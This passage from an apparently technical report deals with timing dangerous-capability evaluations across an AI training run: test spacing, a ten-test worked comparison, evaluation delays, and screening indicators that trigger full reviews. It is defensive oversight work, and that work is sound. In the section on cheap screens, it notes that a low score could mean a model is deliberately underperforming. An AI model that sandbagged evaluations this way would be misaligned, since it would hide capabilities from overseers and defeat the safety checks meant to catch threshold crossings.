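When the number of tests is fixed, a similar argument applies, and their density should be proportional to the square root of the probability of a crossing. A stretch of training where a crossing is nine times as likely should therefore get three times as many tests, though most people would concentrate them more. The exact positions matter little. In a numerical example, Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule with three simpler approximations, and the total costs differed by less than half a percent.

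Testing also has to continue past the expected crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model tests of increasing severity as an AI model becomes more dangerous. In their model, the chance of never noticing that the AI has passed a threshold is e^(−R), where R is the total sensitivity of the tests above the threshold. On a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, weak but consistent testing missed the crossing just under 10% of the time. When sensitivity dropped sharply above level 6, the figure rose to 40%. They vary the severity of the tests, not the choice of checkpoints, but their advice also applies to choosing checkpoints. A fixed budget should be split between the current frontier and what lies beyond it, to limit how late a crossing can be detected.

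### An illustration with ten tests

The following comparison is a calculation on the example run, not an experiment. The developer has ten tests with equal numbers of questions, expects a midpoint of 10^24.5 FLOP and a slope of 4, and wants to know when the score passes 20%. There are three candidate schedules:

- **Even:** one test at every doubling of compute, from 2 × 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP.
- **D-optimal:** five tests each at 1.3 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
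- **Capped gap:** five tests at fourfold steps (0.4, 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 × 10^24 FLOP), plus five near the expected crossing (0.63, 0.79, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 × 10^24).

Four of the five extra tests come before the expected crossing because detecting it late is worse than detecting it early. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the developer should be ready when it estimates a 10% chance that the crossing has already happened. With a standard deviation of 0.35 in log compute, this happens at about a third of the compute at which it expects the crossing.

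In the table, delay is the factor by which compute grows between the crossing and the next test. If no test remains, delay is the growth factor from the crossing to the end of training, which assumes that the developer tests the finished model before release.

| True curve | Measure | Even | D-optimal | Capped gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | D-efficiency | 65% | 100% | 66% |
| As assumed | Efficiency for the crossing | 31% | 50% | 57% |
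| As assumed | Delay | 1.1 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Midpoint ten times earlier | D-efficiency | 41% | 12% | 34% |
| Midpoint ten times earlier | Delay | 1.4 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Midpoint ten times later | D-efficiency | 54% | 12% | 36% |
| Midpoint ten times later | Delay | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Sudden step between 0.63 and 2.0 × 10^24 | Longest delay | 2.0 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Sudden step anywhere | Longest delay | 2.0 | 13 | 4.0 |

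D-efficiency has no meaning for a sudden step, which has no slope to estimate.

The D-optimal schedule gives poor warning of the crossing even when the assumed curve is correct. Its first five tests come just before the crossing, when the score is 18%, and the next ones come when the score is already 82%. A developer could fit the curve to the first five scores and forecast the crossing well, but only by trusting the assumed slope.

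The even schedule does surprisingly well. With 100 questions per test, its standard error for the crossing is about 8% in compute, against 6% for the capped-gap schedule, and its delay never exceeds a doubling of compute. The 1.1 in the first delay row is partly luck, because a test happens to fall just after the expected crossing. The model's expected score there is 23%, but a 100-question test has roughly a one-in-five chance of returning less than 20%. If it does, the capped-gap schedule tests again at 1.4 times the compute at the crossing, and the even schedule at 2.2 times.

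The extra tests near the crossing are worthwhile only if the developer is confident about where the crossing will fall. If crossings outside the window from 0.63 to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP are equally likely anywhere on the log scale, the capped-gap schedule has the shorter average delay only when the developer puts more than about 55% probability on that window, which is a lot of confidence to have about a new capability.

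The developer can avoid most of this risk by holding some of the extra tests back. Under the assumed curve, the first two should give about 14 correct answers out of 200. If the capability is arriving ten times later, they will probably give none. The developer can then move the other three tests to the middles of the remaining fourfold gaps, which restores a test at every doubling for the rest of the run. The only lasting drawback is the fourfold gap at the start, where a capability that arrives unexpectedly early could go unnoticed.

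### When the evaluation takes longer than the gap

All these delays exclude the time it takes to get evaluation results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers in this industry body, estimates that mostly automated comparisons take days. Tests of specific dangerous skills in a model near a threshold can take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the findings need investigation.

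Suppose the example run lasts 90 days at constant speed. It passes the 20% threshold after about 31 hours. If a two-week evaluation starts at the next scheduled checkpoint, three hours later, then by the time the result arrives, the run has used twelve times as much compute as it had at the crossing. Better spacing can't shorten this delay much, because nearly all of it is the evaluation. If the capability arrives ten times later, the run crosses the threshold on day 13, and the same calculation for the even schedule gives a factor of 2.9, still mostly due to the evaluation.

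So early in a run, the developer has to either pause training until the result arrives or find a test that finishes within hours. Pausing for a single two-week evaluation makes this run 16% longer. Holding tests back, as suggested above, also requires the developer to see one result before choosing the next checkpoint.

### Cheap screens that trigger a full evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum describes such quick tests as leading indicators. Some developers track the model's loss on text, or its scores on automated benchmarks, throughout training and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. A large jump in a risk-relevant area may prompt an immediate investigation and more thorough testing. An unexpectedly low score may do the same, since the test could be broken or the model could be deliberately underperforming. Some developers have begun building real-time dashboards for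 these indicators, though in April 2025 this was not yet established practice.

A developer with a screening test can save some of its ten full evaluations to follow up alarms. Suppose it keeps the five tests at fourfold steps and saves the other five for alarms from a screen run at 100 checkpoints, evenly spaced in log compute. If a crossing is equally likely anywhere on that scale, the average delay is shorter than with ten evenly spaced tests as long as the screen misses fewer than about 47% of crossings, so even a mediocre screen is worth having. The longest possible delay is still a factor of four in compute, because a missed crossing stays hidden until the next scheduled test.

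False alarms limit how sensitive the screen can be. If each checkpoint independently has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, the developer should expect two unnecessary evaluations, with less than a 2% chance of needing more than the five saved for alarms. At 5%, the developer should expect five unnecessary evaluations, with a 38% chance of needing more than five. If the saved evaluations run out, the team would have to find more money or ignore an alarm. Repeated false alarms may also teach people to dismiss the next one.

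The miss rate is harder to estimate. According to the Forum, nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark improvement translates into real-world ability, so a screen can miss a dangerous capability because it measures the wrong thing. Repeating the screen at the next checkpoint doesn't help in that case. A good record on one capability also doesn't guarantee much about another. Howe found that a precursor that was reliable in one artificial language gave false alarms in a different one.

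A developer that runs full evaluations only after an alarm will never discover what its screen misses. Only scheduled tests can reveal those misses. Each capability typically crosses its threshold only once per run, so estimating the miss rate usefully requires records from many capabilities and several generations of models. Until those records exist, the developer should cap the largest gap between tests as if the screen might fail.
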